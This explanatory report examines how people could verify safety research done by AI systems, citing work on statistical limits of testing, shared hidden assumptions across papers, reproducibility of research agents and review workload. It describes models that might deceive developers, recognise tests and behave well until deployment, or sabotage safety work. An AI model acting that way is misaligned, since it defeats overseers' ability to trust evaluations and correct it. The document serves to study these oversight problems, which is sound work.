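A report might conclude that a company's next model will not deceive its developers, and cite hundreds of experiments on existing models, each with code and data. A reviewer could rerun the experiments, and AI can already do much of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which models try to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

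The reviewer could also check whether the cited papers support the claims, which would have exposed several of the bad proofs in First Proof. They could look for a counterexample by trying to get a similar model to deceive. If the report's theory predicts how deception changes with a model's size or training, the reviewer could test the prediction on a new model.

Even if every check succeeded, the conclusion might not follow. A claim that a model will never deceive covers every situation it might face, so a short list of successful tests can't prove it. If a model shows no deception in 10,000 test conversations, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 deceptive conversations a day if it had a million. This limit applies only if the tests resemble real use, and a model that recognised the tests could behave well until it was deployed.

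Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of argument for the British government's AI Security Institute in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They conclude that research done by AI could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the AIs are not secretly sabotaging the work. Somebody has to judge how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and how far different pieces of evidence depend on the same assumptions, and people may be systematically bad at both.

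Their example is a set of ten papers that each suggest a model is safe. Suppose a safe model would pass the experiment in every paper, and a deceptive one would have a 50% chance of passing each. Someone who began at even odds and treated the papers as independent would put the chance of deception at about 0.1% after ten passes. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rest on a false assumption, in which case any model would pass, the chance of deception is about 9%. Another 90 papers with the same assumption would barely change that figure. Each paper could be correct given its assumption, so a reviewer who read them one at a time would have no reason to object.

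Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI. Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss, and copies of one model may share the same errors. AI may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an AI doing safety research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of the experiment to the model being tested. A reviewer who noticed the name could fix it in seconds.

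Scientists in other fields correct such mistakes by continuing to experiment. Physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible medium after experiments failed to detect it and Einstein offered a better theory. With a powerful AI system, the evidence that a safety assessment was wrong might come only after the system has been released and has done damage.

Debate might help with parts of the argument, but Bowkis and colleagues, who include debate's co-inventor Geoffrey Irving, say that existing versions don't deal adequately with evidence that shares hidden assumptions. Another idea is to have an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can examine closely. A second system would test the condensed version by trying to predict the original conclusions from it. People would have less to read, but the condensed version could preserve an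 error that runs through all the original research.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in 2026 that whether people can solve alignment once AI fully drives its own improvement is "something we are least certain about". The company warned that rare cases of bad behaviour could become more frequent and less well understood as each system builds the next.

### How much checking happens now

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work. The estimate relies partly on AI judgment, because Anthropic based it on ratings from its own models, and it does not show how thoroughly the supervisors checked the results.

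Models are also getting better at choosing the next step in research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. As people leave more of these choices to AI, a reviewer who sees only the finished work may not learn which experiments were never run.

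Outsiders often lack what they need to check AI-led research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out parts of the research process, mostly in computer science. Developers had released code for 83% of them. Only 38% came with the random seeds or detailed records needed to reproduce a run, and the same share reported any method for checking whether a result was new. Nine systems could run an experiment and use the result to choose the next one, but only one had outside validation built into that loop, and it predated modern language models. The sample is small, and the reviewers agreed less on novelty checks than on which materials were public. Most of the missing records would be easy to publish, so this part of the problem is simpler to fix than the limits of human judgment.

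The volume of research is harder to deal with. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a system that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or one every two and a half hours. At Leike's figure of 12 hours of reviewing per paper, one person would need about 2,000 hours to review them, or roughly a year of full-time work.

Pal and Mueller built a tool that maps such papers by topic, apparent novelty and the weaknesses an automated reviewer found, so that people can decide which to read. In the 103 papers they analysed, the reviewer often criticised the lower-scoring ones for weak comparisons with existing methods and too little statistical testing. The tool can direct people to problems the reviewer found, but if the reviewer misses an error, the paper may score well and end up low on the list for human review.
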